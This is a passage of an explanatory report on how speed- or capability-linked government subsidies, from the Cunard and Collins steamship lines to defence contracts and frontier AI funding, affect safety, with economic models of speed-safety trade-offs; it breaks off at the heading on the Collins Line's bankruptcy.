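# Performance-Linked Government Subsidies for Strategic Technologies and Their Effects on Safety

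## What are performance-linked subsidies?

A performance-linked subsidy is public support whose amount or continuation depends on a measured result. The support may be cash, a loan, a shareholding, computing power or a contract priced above the market rate. The result may be a ship's speed, a train's arrival time or an AI model's score. Governments have often used such subsidies for strategic technologies, which are those they expect national power, security or economic position to depend on. Mail steamships were an early example. Governments later subsidized air mail, nuclear weapons plants, spacecraft, electric-car batteries, vaccines and frontier AI developers in this way. Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day.

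People were asking whether paying for speed or capability makes a technology less safe as early as the 1850s. They were asking about the Collins Line, an American steamship company that received a mail subsidy for fast Atlantic crossings and lost two of its ships.

A technology is strategic if the government expects it to benefit the nation, even if that expectation is mistaken. When the British Parliament debated a subsidy for fast Atlantic liners in the early 1900s, one speaker in Hansard, the official record of its debates, appealed to the prestige of the flag and the need to outdo Germany's 23-knot ships. In *Ocean mail service*, a document on a bill to raise mail pay rates, American supporters argued more practically for a merchant fleet that could also serve as a naval reserve.

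### The forms of support

Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient. Contributions include grants, loans, guarantees, equity investments, forgone taxes, purchases, and the supply of goods or services. The benefit is harder to establish because it depends on how the government's terms compare with the market's. A government loan confers a benefit if the company pays less on it than it would on a comparable commercial loan, and an equity investment does if private investors would not usually have made it. The government also confers a benefit if it pays more than the market price for a purchase, or charges less than the market price for a service such as computing power.

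Britain's 1903 agreement with the Cunard shipping company combined several of these forms. Under the terms reported in Marine Review's *Position of the Cunard Steamship Co* (1903), Cunard would build two very fast liners, the future Lusitania and Mauretania. The government would lend up to £2.6 million for them at 2¾ per cent, pay £150,000 a year for twenty years, and pay another £68,000 a year for carrying the mails. The mail money matched what Cunard already received, so it looks like an ordinary purchase. The £150,000 came from the Navy's budget and, according to a written answer in Hansard (1910), gave the government a call on all of Cunard's ships. But the government already had the right to hire or buy them, as Marine Review's correspondent pointed out, so the Navy's money mostly paid for speed.

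The loan was also a subsidy, though the Treasury would not state its value. When an MP asked for the total value of the deal to Cunard, including the difference between the loan's interest rate and the market rate, the minister declined to say what the market rate was (Hansard, 1906). The committee that advised on the scheme had assumed 5 per cent. At that rate, Cunard would have saved £58,500 in interest on the £2.6 million loan in the first year and about £614,000 over twenty years of equal repayments, which adds a fifth to the £3 million total of the annual payments.

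The same committee also suggested making the government the registered owner of at least 33/64 of each subsidised ship to prevent its sale to foreigners. The company would still manage the ship and keep the profits.

Purchase contracts are the form of subsidy most easily mistaken for ordinary business. An American act of 1891 let the Post Office sign ocean mail contracts at rates above normal postage, and according to *Ocean mail service*, no other law then in force did so. Loan guarantees are also easy to miss because they cost the state nothing until a borrower defaults. According to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a guarantee for AI infrastructure in late 2025, then used vaguer wording after an outcry.

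### What the payer measures and how it pays

Payment terms differ in what the payer measures and how the measurement determines the payment. The payer can measure speed, punctuality, frequency of service, capability or date of delivery. It can pay a rate per unit, such as a mile or a pound of mail, or pay only if the recipient reaches a threshold. A penalty clause cuts the payment when the recipient misses a deadline or service level. A milestone payment is a fixed sum paid when the recipient completes a defined step. In a contest, the payer compares rivals and drops the losers.

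| Programme | What the payer measured | How it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cunard's two fast liners, 1903 agreement | Speed: an average of 24½ knots at sea | Threshold: £150,000 a year if both ships could reach it; otherwise an arbitrator set the sum |
| Mail steamers between San Francisco and Sydney, nineteenth century | Punctuality: hours early or late on a 600-hour passage | Penalty clause: £4 off for each hour late, with a £5 bonus for each hour early, up to 36 hours |
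| Pacific Mail steamers, San Francisco to Panama, from 1892 | Frequency: 36 trips a year, later 52 | Rate per unit: 66⅔ cents a mile, later $1 |
| Cunard again | Delivery: the first sailing of each ship | Close to a milestone payment: each sailing started £75,000 a year |
| South Korea's contest among AI developers | Capability of each team's model | Contest: the government drops teams round by round |

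The Pacific Mail figures come from *Ocean mail service*, which lists the route among those that contractors gave up before the term ended.

A threshold can apply to what a machine can do or to what it does on a given day, and the two kinds put pressure on different people. Cunard's ships had to be capable of 24½ knots in moderate weather. For each mail voyage, the company promised the shortest time "consistent with prudent navigation" rather than a fixed number of hours. One MP complained in Hansard (1904) that he could find nothing to bind Cunard to any speed. Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor, replied that a fixed number of hours would have needed a margin for bad weather and accidents, and that the looser wording was more effective. Under that wording, a captain could slow down in fog without losing the company money. The pressure fell on the designers instead, and an extra knot was expensive.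 The government's committee estimated that a company would need £110,000 a year to cover the losses on a 24-knot ship and £149,000 on a 25-knot one.

A subsidy is attribute-based when its rate rises with a measured property of the product. The 1891 act worked this way. Ships of at least 8,000 tons could earn $4 a mile if they were "capable of maintaining a speed of twenty knots", according to the text of the act reprinted in *Ocean mail service*. The next class, at 16 knots and 5,000 tons, could earn $2. An 18-knot ship therefore earned no more than a 16-knot one, and an owner who could reach 20 knots had a strong reason to do so.

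The choice of unit matters just as much. The first private carriers of American air mail received a share of the postage, which did not grow with distance, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records that they flew only the shortest routes in their zones. Congress switched to $3 a pound in 1926 to correct this. In 1930 it switched again, to as much as $1.25 a mile for carriers that offered at least 25 cubic feet of cargo space. The Commission's *Airmail and the Growth of the Airlines* reports that carriers earned this rate whether or not the plane carried anything.

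### Incentive fees and award fees

American government contracts use two further terms, both of which concern the contractor's profit. An incentive fee follows a formula that the parties fix in advance. In its simplest form it depends on cost:

fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

with a minimum and a maximum. Suppose that the target cost is $100 million, the target fee $8 million and the contractor's share 20 per cent. A contractor that overspends by $10 million then earns $6 million. Similar formulas can reward technical results or early delivery. *Subpart 16.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, gives missile range and aircraft speed as examples.

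An award fee depends on the government's periodic judgement. A board rates the contractor against a written plan, and an official decides how much of a pool of money to release. A contractor rated "excellent" earns 91 to 100 per cent of the pool, one rated "satisfactory" earns at most half, and one rated below satisfactory earns nothing. The rules reserve this method for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets. It should suit safety for that reason, but the rules define performance in terms of cost, schedule and technical results, so a safety criterion has to be included under one of these or in a separate clause.

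The current version of these rules, the *FAR Overhaul*, warns that a contract that focuses on one goal "may jeopardize control over the others". The older text also told officials to balance incentives on individual characteristics, so that none was overemphasized at the expense of the whole product, and to specify how they would test the results, but the revised rule drops both instructions. Defense Department officials have had to use the revised rule since 16 March 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16*.

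Whether such contracts are subsidies is debatable. Trade law tests for a subsidy by comparing the price the government pays with the market price, but there is no market price for work that only the government buys, such as running a nuclear weapons plant or preparing the Space Shuttle for flight. This report includes these contracts because the contractor, like a subsidised shipowner, has to choose between effort that raises the payment and effort that does not.

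### Payment conditions and safety regulations

A safety regulation applies to everyone who carries out an activity, whether or not the state pays them, while a payment condition binds only the recipient. A regulator can usually stop the work, but the usual sanction for breaching a payment condition is a smaller payment, which the recipient may decide to accept. If early completion earns $5 million and a safety lapse would cost $1 million in fees, the condition alone will not make the recipient slow down.

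A contract also binds the government. When an MP asked whether the nation could stop paying Cunard, the minister answered that the agreement bound the government for twenty years as long as the company kept to its terms (Hansard, 1908). If the negotiators had left out a safety condition, the government could not have added it later without Cunard's consent, though Parliament could still have changed the law for all ships.

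The two tools can be used together. The US Energy Department, which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants, lets its contracting officers cut a contractor's otherwise earned fee if the contractor fails to meet safety requirements. *Subpart 942.71—Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives* (2024) requires an officer to coordinate with the department's enforcement office before cutting a fee over a breach of its worker-safety regulations. A senior official must agree to the cut, and must also agree to any decision not to cut the fee after a serious failure. An older version of the clause, on the legal site FindLaw, set the cut at 26 to 100 per cent of the period's fee for the most serious failures and at no more than 10 per cent for the least serious.

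A safety gate is a safety approval that someone other than the recipient must give before any payment or deployment. One example is a drug regulator's authorisation of a vaccine that the government has already ordered. A gate is stricter than a fee cut because the recipient cannot skip it by giving up part of its profit.

### Why safety is hard to pay for

Punctuality can be measured every day. The first fast mail train between New York and Chicago ran from September 1875 to July 1876, and *The Fast Mail* (Romanski, 2005) reports that it reached Chicago late three times. A postmaster could have based a bonus or a fine on that record within months.

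Deaths are much rarer. Romanski also reports that 94 railway mail clerks were killed and 821 seriously injured from 1877 to 1896. That is fewer than five deaths a year nationwide, so most railways would have had none in most years, however careful they were. If good practice halved the yearly chance of a fatal wreck from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a careful operator would have a 90 per cent chance of a decade without one, and a careless operator would have an 82 per cent chance. Ten years without a fatal wreck would do little to distinguish them, and a bonus for a clean record would mostly reward luck.

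The payer can measure precautions instead, such as inspections or training hours, but a recipient can complete these as a formality without making anything safer. Economists call the underlying difficulty the multitask problem, in which rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that is hard to measure. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem to explain why employers may pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output.

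Harm also tends to appear late, after the funder has paid. One answer is a clawback, the funder's right to recover money already paid when the recipient breaks a condition. A Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) directs officials to consider reducing or recovering award fees when a contractor causes death or serious injury. But the matching clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Award Fee Reduction or Denial for Jeopardizing the Health or Safety* (2011), applies only after a legal proceeding or a department investigation has established fault, and by then the managers who made the decision may have moved to other jobs.

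That rule also covers only the government's own personnel, so a bystander's death does not count. This is common because the parties to a contract tend to protect themselves. When Washington subsidised the transcontinental railroads with land and cheap loans, it secured low rates for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single line had no such protection and, as Brookings notes, paid as much as the market would bear. Accidents can likewise harm people who had no say in the terms, such as passengers, neighbours or those on other ships.

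### Telling the effect of the terms from everything else

Four questions help to establish whether a subsidy caused an accident: what its terms rewarded, what the recipient changed in response, what went wrong, and whether comparable operators without the subsidy did the same. The sinking of a subsidised ship, for example, is not enough on its own to show that the subsidy was the cause.

The second question matters because a company that already meets the target can collect the reward without changing anything. Answering the third requires a specific failure with a traceable cause. The fast mail's punctuality and the count of clerks' deaths are not enough to show that speed killed the clerks, because the count covers slow trains as well as fast ones, includes falls and drownings, and begins the year after the original fast mail stopped running.

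Accounts of disasters most often skip the fourth question. Fast liners show why it matters. The speaker who praised British prestige also told the Commons that Atlantic steamers had gone from 18 knots in 1887 to 23, and that ordinary commerce would probably have pushed them further. If so, the subsidy can only have added some extra knots or brought them sooner. Some technologies have no unsubsidised operator, so the next best comparison is the same recipient before and after its terms changed, as with the air mail carriers in 1926. That comparison is weaker, because the weather, the machines and the managers may have changed too.

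## Why can paying for speed make a technology less safe?

Anyone who runs a ship, a power plant or a launch site divides effort among many tasks, and a funder usually pays for only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their multitask model to work out what happens to the others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. In another, homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the clause would be easy to write. Commercial buyers often do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that commercial buildings are more standardized, so the buyer can check the quality of the work. If a homeowner paid for punctuality, the builder might finish on time but take less care with work that is hard to check.

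In the model of the builder, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some good work without a bonus. A strong enough reward for one task can draw effort away from that work.

### Speed and safety in the model

The same reasoning applies to a shipping company that chooses a level of speed, s, and a level of safety, a. Suppose that its costs are:

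cost = ½(s² + a²) + γsa

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of speed or safety costs more than the one before. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, determines how speed affects the cost of safety. Going faster makes safety more expensive if γ is positive and cheaper if γ is negative.

The funder pays β (beta) for each unit of speed and nothing for safety, which it cannot measure. The company still values safety at b per unit, perhaps out of conscience or because it does not want to lose its ship. It therefore chooses s and a to maximize:

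βs + ba − ½(s² + a²) − γsa

At the best choice, one more unit of speed or safety would bring in exactly what it costs:

β = s + γa

b = a + γs

Solving these two equations gives:

s = (β − γb) / (1 − γ²)

a = (b − γβ) / (1 − γ²)

The payment for speed enters the formula for safety as −γβ. A higher payment therefore reduces safety if γ is positive, increases it if γ is negative and has no effect if γ is zero. The table shows the results when b = 1.

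| Link between speed and safety (γ) | Payment for speed (β) | Speed (s) | Safety (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With γ at 0.5, raising the payment by half doubles speed and halves safety. At a payment of 2, safety would fall to zero. The company values safety as much as before, but safety is harder to provide when more effort goes into speed. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured γ for a steamship.

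The model also gives the payment that is best for society. If a unit of speed is worth V to society and a unit of safety is worth A, the best payment is:

β = V − γ(A − b)

Suppose that speed is worth 2 and safety 3, and that the company values safety at 1. The funder should then pay 1 per unit of speed if γ is 0.5, and 3 if γ is −0.5. The second payment is more than speed is worth because it also buys safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula, in which the best payment also falls if the agent dislikes risk and the rewarded task is hard to measure accurately.

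### What makes speed and safety compete

Speed and safety are substitutes (γ is positive) when they need the same staff, time or weight. A mechanic repairing an engine for the next departure cannot inspect the lifeboats, and a designer who adds a ton of machinery has a ton less for strengthening the hull. They are complements (γ is negative) when the same work improves both. A reliable engine keeps a ship on schedule and stops it from drifting onto rocks, and good maintenance reduces both delays and accidents.

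Paying for speed can improve safety at first, then reduce it as the pressure grows. A shipping company might first become more punctual by maintaining its engines better, but later be able to save another hour only by continuing to sail in fog. The effect also depends on how long the company has to respond, because it can buy a better ship in three years but can only run the old one harder in a week.

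Bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, are a clear case of substitutes. Before 2007, some earned a share of each fare and others earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two systems on similar routes. Where drivers earned a share of each fare, passengers waited 13 per cent less time for a bus, but there were 67 per cent more accidents per kilometre. These drivers competed to reach waiting passengers first, and even paid people at bus stops to tell them how far ahead the previous bus was. A survey for an earlier version of the study (Johnson et al., 2005) found that 63 per cent of them always tried to overtake when they caught up with the bus in front.

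Performance pay also seems to make manual work more dangerous. Workers on piece rates and bonuses have more injuries, but this could be because reckless people choose such jobs or because dangerous firms offer them. To account for this, *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury* (Artz and Heywood, 2015) followed the same workers at the same employers over time. The risk of injury still rose substantially when manual workers moved to performance pay.

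English hospitals provide evidence that pressure for speed can also improve safety. Since 2004, their emergency departments have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the weekly target paid a fine of $300 for each late patient, compared with the $140 it received for treating an average one. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent. The gain shrank to 3 per cent after a year.

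The target did distort decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted some patients to a ward mainly to meet the target, which added about 5 per cent to the government's payments for inpatients. But deaths fell most among the types of patients whose waits fell most, so faster treatment probably explains the benefit. The estimate is less direct than the one for Santiago. The target applied to the whole country, leaving no comparable hospitals without it, so Gruber and colleagues had to infer what would have happened otherwise from the unusual number of patients who left just before the four-hour mark. Arriving early also doesn't make a mail ship's passengers safer, whereas speed is part of good care in an emergency department.

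### When a fair fine has a bad result

A penalty clause can cause harm even if the fine exactly equals the damage from a delay. Suppose an operator pays $10,000 for arriving late. Hurrying would avoid the fine but add a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the operator $20 million and society as a whole $200 million.

| | Operator | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from arriving on time | $10,000 | $10,000 |
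| Expected cost of the added accident risk | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Net result of hurrying | +$8,000 | −$10,000 |

The operator hurries because it pays the full cost of a delay but only a tenth of the cost of an accident. Each time it hurries, society loses $10,000 on average. The fine is the right size, since it matches what the delay costs society. If the operator had to pay the full cost of an accident, the same fine would lead it to slow down.

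An operator that hurried on 1,000 trips a year would save $10 million in fines and have, on average, one extra accident per decade. There would be about a 37 per cent chance of no extra accidents in a given decade, in which case its managers could sincerely believe that hurrying was safe.

### Distorted measures

A funder might try to solve the problem by choosing a better measure. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is how much the actions that improve the measure differ from those that improve what the payer wants. Risk is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the recipient's control.

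Baker expressed distortion as the angle θ between two arrows, one showing how much each action adds to the payer's goal and the other showing how much each action adds to the measure. The measure has no distortion if the arrows point the same way, and improving it does nothing for the goal if they are at right angles. In the simplest case, where the recipient does only what it is paid for and luck plays no part, the best possible payment scheme achieves a share of the potential benefit equal to cos²θ.

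If a unit of effort on safety is worth twice as much as a unit on speed, a payment based only on speed can capture at most 20 per cent of the potential benefit. A payment that counted speed and safety equally would still give safety too little weight, but it could capture 90 per cent. A funder can therefore gain a lot from even a rough measure of safety.

Measures that better reflect a funder's goals often depend more on luck. Accident losses are very close to what the funder cares about, but accidents are so rare that the losses mostly reflect luck. Arrival times depend much less on luck but leave out most of what matters, so a funder who wants a reliable measure will often end up with one that poorly reflects its goals.

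This distortion can be hard to see in past records. Before anyone pays for punctuality, the most punctual ships may well be the best maintained, so punctuality looks like a good sign of safety. Once there is a bonus, a captain can earn it by taking risks as well as by maintaining the ship, and punctuality may no longer indicate safety.

### Thresholds and contests

How a payment depends on performance affects how much risk the recipient takes. Suppose a contractor earns $10 million if its aircraft reaches 500 miles an hour and nothing if it does not. A cautious design would certainly reach 490. A riskier one has an even chance of reaching 510 or 470, so its average speed is also 490. The cautious design earns nothing, while the riskier one earns $5 million on average. If the funder instead paid $20,000 for each mile an hour, both designs would earn the same on average and the contractor would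 have no reason to gamble.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) presents a general model in which an agent can add risk to a project without changing its average result. The agent does so wherever the payment rises more and more steeply, as it does just below a threshold. The paper gives the example of executives who are about to miss a quarterly earnings target and cut maintenance to reach it, which improves the quarter's figures but may lead to a large loss later. If the agent cares only about average earnings and has limited losses, the payer does best with a constant rate per unit. If adding risk is costly for the agent, a payment that rises slightly more steeply can still be worthwhile.

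For payers who have more to fear from a very bad result than to gain from a very good one, *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter, 2016) recommends a payment that rises quickly at low performance and then roughly levels off. Its examples of such payers include hospital patients and food-safety regulators. Cunard's 1903 agreement let an arbitrator set the payment for ships that fell short of its speed threshold, so a ship that narrowly missed it might still have earned most of the money.

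In an elimination contest, the result a contestant needs to stay in depends on how well the rivals perform. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models contestants who choose how fast to work, where working faster raises their best possible result but leads to more mistakes. They take more risk when they have more rivals and when the rivals are closer, because a cautious contestant then has almost no chance of winning. The paper tests this on biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. Athletes who skied faster just before shooting missed more targets, and athletes skied faster when more competitors were close by.

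Professional golf offers a way to test how the threat of elimination affects competitors. Most tournaments drop all but about 70 players halfway through, and those who miss the cut win nothing. Adams and Waddell (2017), in *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination*, studied 526 tournaments and found that players improved when they were in danger of being dropped. About 23 per cent of the improvement came from risky shots that succeeded. The effects were strongest among weaker players and those near the cut. Much of the improvement therefore came from better play, which is a reason for funders to hold contests.

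Car racing is a closer parallel than golf to technologies whose accidents can harm other people, because a golfer's failed gamble hurts only the golfer. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in the playoff races of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) found that drivers took more risks when many lower-ranked rivals were close enough to pass them. Models of technology races apply similar reasoning to rival AI developers.

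### Limited liability

The $20 million that the late operator would lose in an accident might be everything it owns. A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it causes, but cannot collect more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company takes too little care when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself would lose at most $100 million.

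Suppose this utility could spend $800,000 on a device that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The device would save society $5 million on average. Under strict liability, the utility has to pay for any accident it causes, but the device saves it only 0.5 per cent of its $100 million, or $500,000, so it does not buy the device.

A negligence rule works better here. Under this rule, the utility pays only if it failed to take proper care, so buying the device removes its liability. This saves it 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million, which makes the device worth buying. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is difficult with a new technology. If the utility's assets were below $80 million, it would not buy the device under either rule.

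Shavell's model ignores that money spent on precautions is no longer available to compensate victims. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it has an accident may therefore sometimes spend more on safety than it should. For subsidized companies, the more common concern is that the subsidy lets a small firm run a dangerous technology at a scale where its own assets could never cover the damage from an accident.

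### A funder who also oversees safety

A government department that pays for a fast ship or an early delivery usually wants to show results. If the same department decides whether the work is safe, it faces a multitask problem of its own. Ministers and the public can see whether it met its deadline, but not easily whether it inspected the work properly. Stopping the work over a safety concern would certainly make the department late, even though the accident it feared might never have happened.

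One possible remedy is to make a separate agency responsible for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Strong incentives for the first worker then don't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. They were writing about employees, so their result supports separate safety agencies only by analogy. A separate agency may also delay a project over a minor risk, because it knows less about the work and gains nothing from speed.

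### What can offset the pressure

In the model, raising the payment for speed (β) leaves safety unchanged if the value the company places on safety (b) rises by γ times as much. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the payment rises from 1 to 1.5, b has to rise from 1 to 1.25. Safety then stays at 0.67, while speed still increases to 1.17. The value placed on safety can rise if the company hires managers and engineers who care about it, or if accidents become more expensive for the company through damage to its reputation, an insurance premium or the loss of its subsidy.

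Hurrying saves the late operator $10,000 and adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, so it will slow down only if an accident would cost it more than $100 million. It already stands to lose $20 million, so damage to its reputation would have to cost it more than $80 million. This is plausible for a passenger line whose customers read about the accident and can switch to a competitor. It is much less likely if the operator's only customer is the government, or if the victims are bystanders rather than customers.

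Insurance can help if the insurer can see what the operator is doing. An insurer that covered the whole $200 million would charge about $20,000 more for a trip on which it knew the operator would hurry, so the operator would rather slow down and pay the fine for lateness. If the insurer can't tell whether the operator will hurry, the premium is the same in both cases. The operator has even less reason to slow down than it would without insurance, because the insurer would cover the $20 million that the operator would otherwise have lost. Shavell points out that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device, but may not know how well the plant trains its staff.

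Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to increase care when insurers can observe it and reduce care when they cannot. Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this may keep out small companies whose work would have been worthwhile.

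The subsidy itself can give the operator a strong reason to be careful. Suppose the operator earns $10 million a year in profit from a subsidy with twenty years left, and an accident would end it. At 5 per cent interest, those profits are worth about $125 million today. An accident would then cost the operator $145 million in total, so it would slow down. With ten years left, the remaining profits are worth only $77 million, the total loss falls to $97 million and hurrying becomes profitable again. The calculation counts only profit because an operator loses little from losing a subsidy that merely covered the cost of the service.

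The operator also has to believe that the government would stop paying. If it saw only a 50% chance of this at the start of the twenty years, its expected loss from an accident would be about $82 million, and it would hurry. A government may well hesitate to cut off the only supplier of a technology it considers strategic. The contract may also oblige the government to keep paying, as Cunard's did.

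## Did its speed subsidy bring down the Collins steamship line?

The Collins Line ran steamships between New York and Liverpool from 1850 to 1858. Edward Knight Collins, a New York shipowner, founded it with a mail subsidy from the American government, which wanted a rival to Britain's Cunard Line. His ships soon took the Atlantic speed record. One of them sank after a collision in fog in 1854, another vanished in 1856, and the company went bankrupt in 1858. An 1891 account, GG Archives' *The Collins Line, The Inman Company, Beginnings of the White Star Line*, blames the bankruptcy on the cost of the speed "required by the Government". The terms of the subsidy only partly support that explanation.

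### What the government paid for

In *An Act providing for the Building and Equipment of four naval Steamships* (1847), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of the Navy to accept a proposal that Collins had submitted a year earlier. A naval constructor had to inspect the ships during construction, and Collins had to design them so that the Navy could cheaply convert them into first-class war steamers. The Navy could take them over at any time or order changes to their machinery. Each ship also had to carry four junior naval officers to stand watch and a Post Office agent to take charge of the mail.

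The act set no speed for Collins's ships and no fine for arriving late. It also did not require lifeboats or bulkheads, the internal walls that stop water from spreading through a damaged hull. Congress relied on what Collins had offered. The same act did set some technical minimums for another contractor, whose ships would carry mail to New Orleans and Central America and needed at least 1,500 tons and 1,000 horsepower.

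The government agreed to pay Collins $385,000 a year for ten years to make 20 round voyages a year. That is $19,250 a voyage, whether the ship took ten days to cross or twelve. Hubbard and Winter (1988), in *North Atlantic Mail Sailings 1840-75*, report that he had to sail twice a month for at least eight months of the year.

American Heritage's *The Unlucky Collins Line* (2025) states that Collins drove his ships at top speed to meet the contract's requirements, which may therefore have included a speed standard. But the act bound the Navy to Collins's own stipulations, so any such standard probably came from him. He also built bigger and more powerful ships than the contract required.

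Collins had raced ships long before he had a subsidy. In the 1830s, he ran sailing packets, ships that left on fixed dates, between New York and Liverpool. According to American Heritage, he timed their departures to match those of the rival Black Ball Line and encouraged people to bet on the winner.

### What speed cost

Collins was supposed to start the service in May 1849, but his first ship, the Atlantic, sailed almost a year late. Sloan, in *The Baltic Goes to Washington*, attributes the delay to the unprecedented size of the engine castings, trouble obtaining materials and the Navy's demand for convertible ships. In 1848, Congress had to tell the Navy to advance money to the mail contractors so that they could finish building their ships.

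The four ships, the Atlantic, Pacific, Arctic and Baltic, were 282 feet long and about 500 tons larger than Cunard's biggest. They had wooden hulls because American mills could not yet make the metal for such a large ship, and paddle wheels because propellers could not yet drive a ship that size fast enough. The Baltic's two engines produced 2,000 horsepower and could hold the ship at 12.5 knots, but they burned what Sloan calls an "appalling" amount of coal.

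The captains often went faster than the designers had planned. The ships were designed for 11.75 knots, but the Arctic averaged 13.06 on a crossing to Liverpool in 1852, according to American Heritage's *The Short Run of the Collins Transatlantic Line* (2024). As a rule of thumb, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, and the coal it burns over a given distance rises with the square. To arrive a day earlier, the Arctic would therefore have needed about 37 per cent more power than at its design speed and burned about 24 per cent more coal.

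The engines broke down often and were expensive to repair. The Atlantic had mechanical trouble on its first crossing and spent three weeks in Liverpool for repairs. The ships also had steam-heated cabins, a barber shop and a room holding 40 tons of ice, which added to costs and took up space that could have earned money.

GG Archives' *The Triple Expansion Engine* reproduces the company's sworn accounts. The four ships cost $2.94 million. The first 28 voyages cost an average of $65,216 each and brought in an average of $48,287, for an average loss of $16,929. The receipts must have included the mail money of $19,250 a voyage, which would otherwise have more than covered the loss. Collins could not raise fares without losing passengers to Cunard, so he went back to the government for more money.

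### The subsidy debate of 1852

In January 1852, Collins asked Congress to raise the subsidy to $858,000 a year. Part of the increase would pay for more sailings. Cunard ran a weekly service to North America in winter, while Collins sailed only once a month, and the government wanted him to match Cunard's New York schedule. He would make 26 voyages a year at $33,000 each. At the old rate, they would have cost $500,500, so about three quarters of the increase came from the higher rate rather than the extra voyages.

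To win votes, Collins sent the Baltic to Washington. The ship ran aground on a mudbank on the way up the Potomac and sat too deep in the water to get beyond Alexandria. The Senate voted 21 to 19 to adjourn so that members could visit. On 2 March, President Fillmore came aboard with several of his cabinet, followed by so many uninvited guests that the crowd reached an estimated 3,000. The uninvited guests took over the lunch, and the naval officer in command wrote in his journal that the President left early, "half famished".

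Senator William Seward of New York argued that the country was in a "contest for the ultimate empire of the ocean" and that Britain had chosen the battlefield. Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio replied that the money would only gratify national vanity by "beating John Bull in a boat-race across the Atlantic". He also thought it absurd to plan on using the ships in war, since Collins had fitted them with expensive mirrors and furniture. Senator Hunter of Virginia challenged Collins's figures for operating expenses, using calculations by the naval engineer Benjamin Isherwood that seemed to refute them.

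In a House speech reproduced by the Canadian Institute for Historical Microreproductions, Joseph Chandler of Pennsylvania defended the subsidy as temporary help for a young industry. He said that the British government had paid Cunard $2.55 million in six years and collected $7.84 million in postage. When a colleague asked why the U.S. government did not give the mail to the lowest bidder, Chandler answered that Britain was backing Cunard, so an American company could not compete without equal backing.

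The bill passed the House by 84 votes to 73, and Fillmore signed it in July. In August, Congress provided the full $858,000 in *An Act making Appropriations for the Transportation of the United States Mail*. But opponents had won a compromise that let Congress cancel the increase at six months' notice at any time after 31 December 1854.

Under this clause, Collins still earned the subsidy by the voyage, but he could keep the larger sum only as long as Congress thought it worthwhile. His supporters had presented that sum as the price of beating Cunard, so he had a strong reason to keep the speed record even if the contract did not reward it.

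### The Arctic and the Pacific

On 27 September 1854, the Arctic was crossing the Grand Banks off Newfoundland at top speed in fog when a small French steamer, the Vesta, struck its starboard side. The blow seemed slight, and the Arctic's captain first sent a boat to help the other ship. He then learned that water was pouring in through a gash below the waterline, and he headed for land. The crew tried to plug the hole with mattresses and canvas, but the water put out the boiler fires. The Arctic sank about twenty miles from the coast, while the Vesta reached St. John's.

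Many of the Arctic's crew, including some officers, rushed to the boats and left the passengers to build rafts. Either there were too few boats or the crew did not fill them properly. The flooding reached both the hold and the engine room, so if the ship had any bulkheads, they did not contain it. By 1891, according to GG Archives, builders were dividing the newest fast liners into 24 watertight compartments.

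Accounts of the death toll differ. American Heritage reports that rescuers saved 86 of the 408 people on board, which means 322 died. Another American Heritage article gives the same total: Collins's wife, two of their children and 319 others. The 1891 account lists only 222 deaths among 268 people. It may have left out the crew, since these ships carried more than 150 crew members in the busy season. But it also wrongly dates the Pacific's departure to June 1856 instead of January, so 322 is the more reliable figure.

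The Pacific disappeared after leaving Liverpool in January 1856. With no survivors and no wreck to examine at the time, nobody could say whether speed contributed to its loss.

### Why the company went bankrupt

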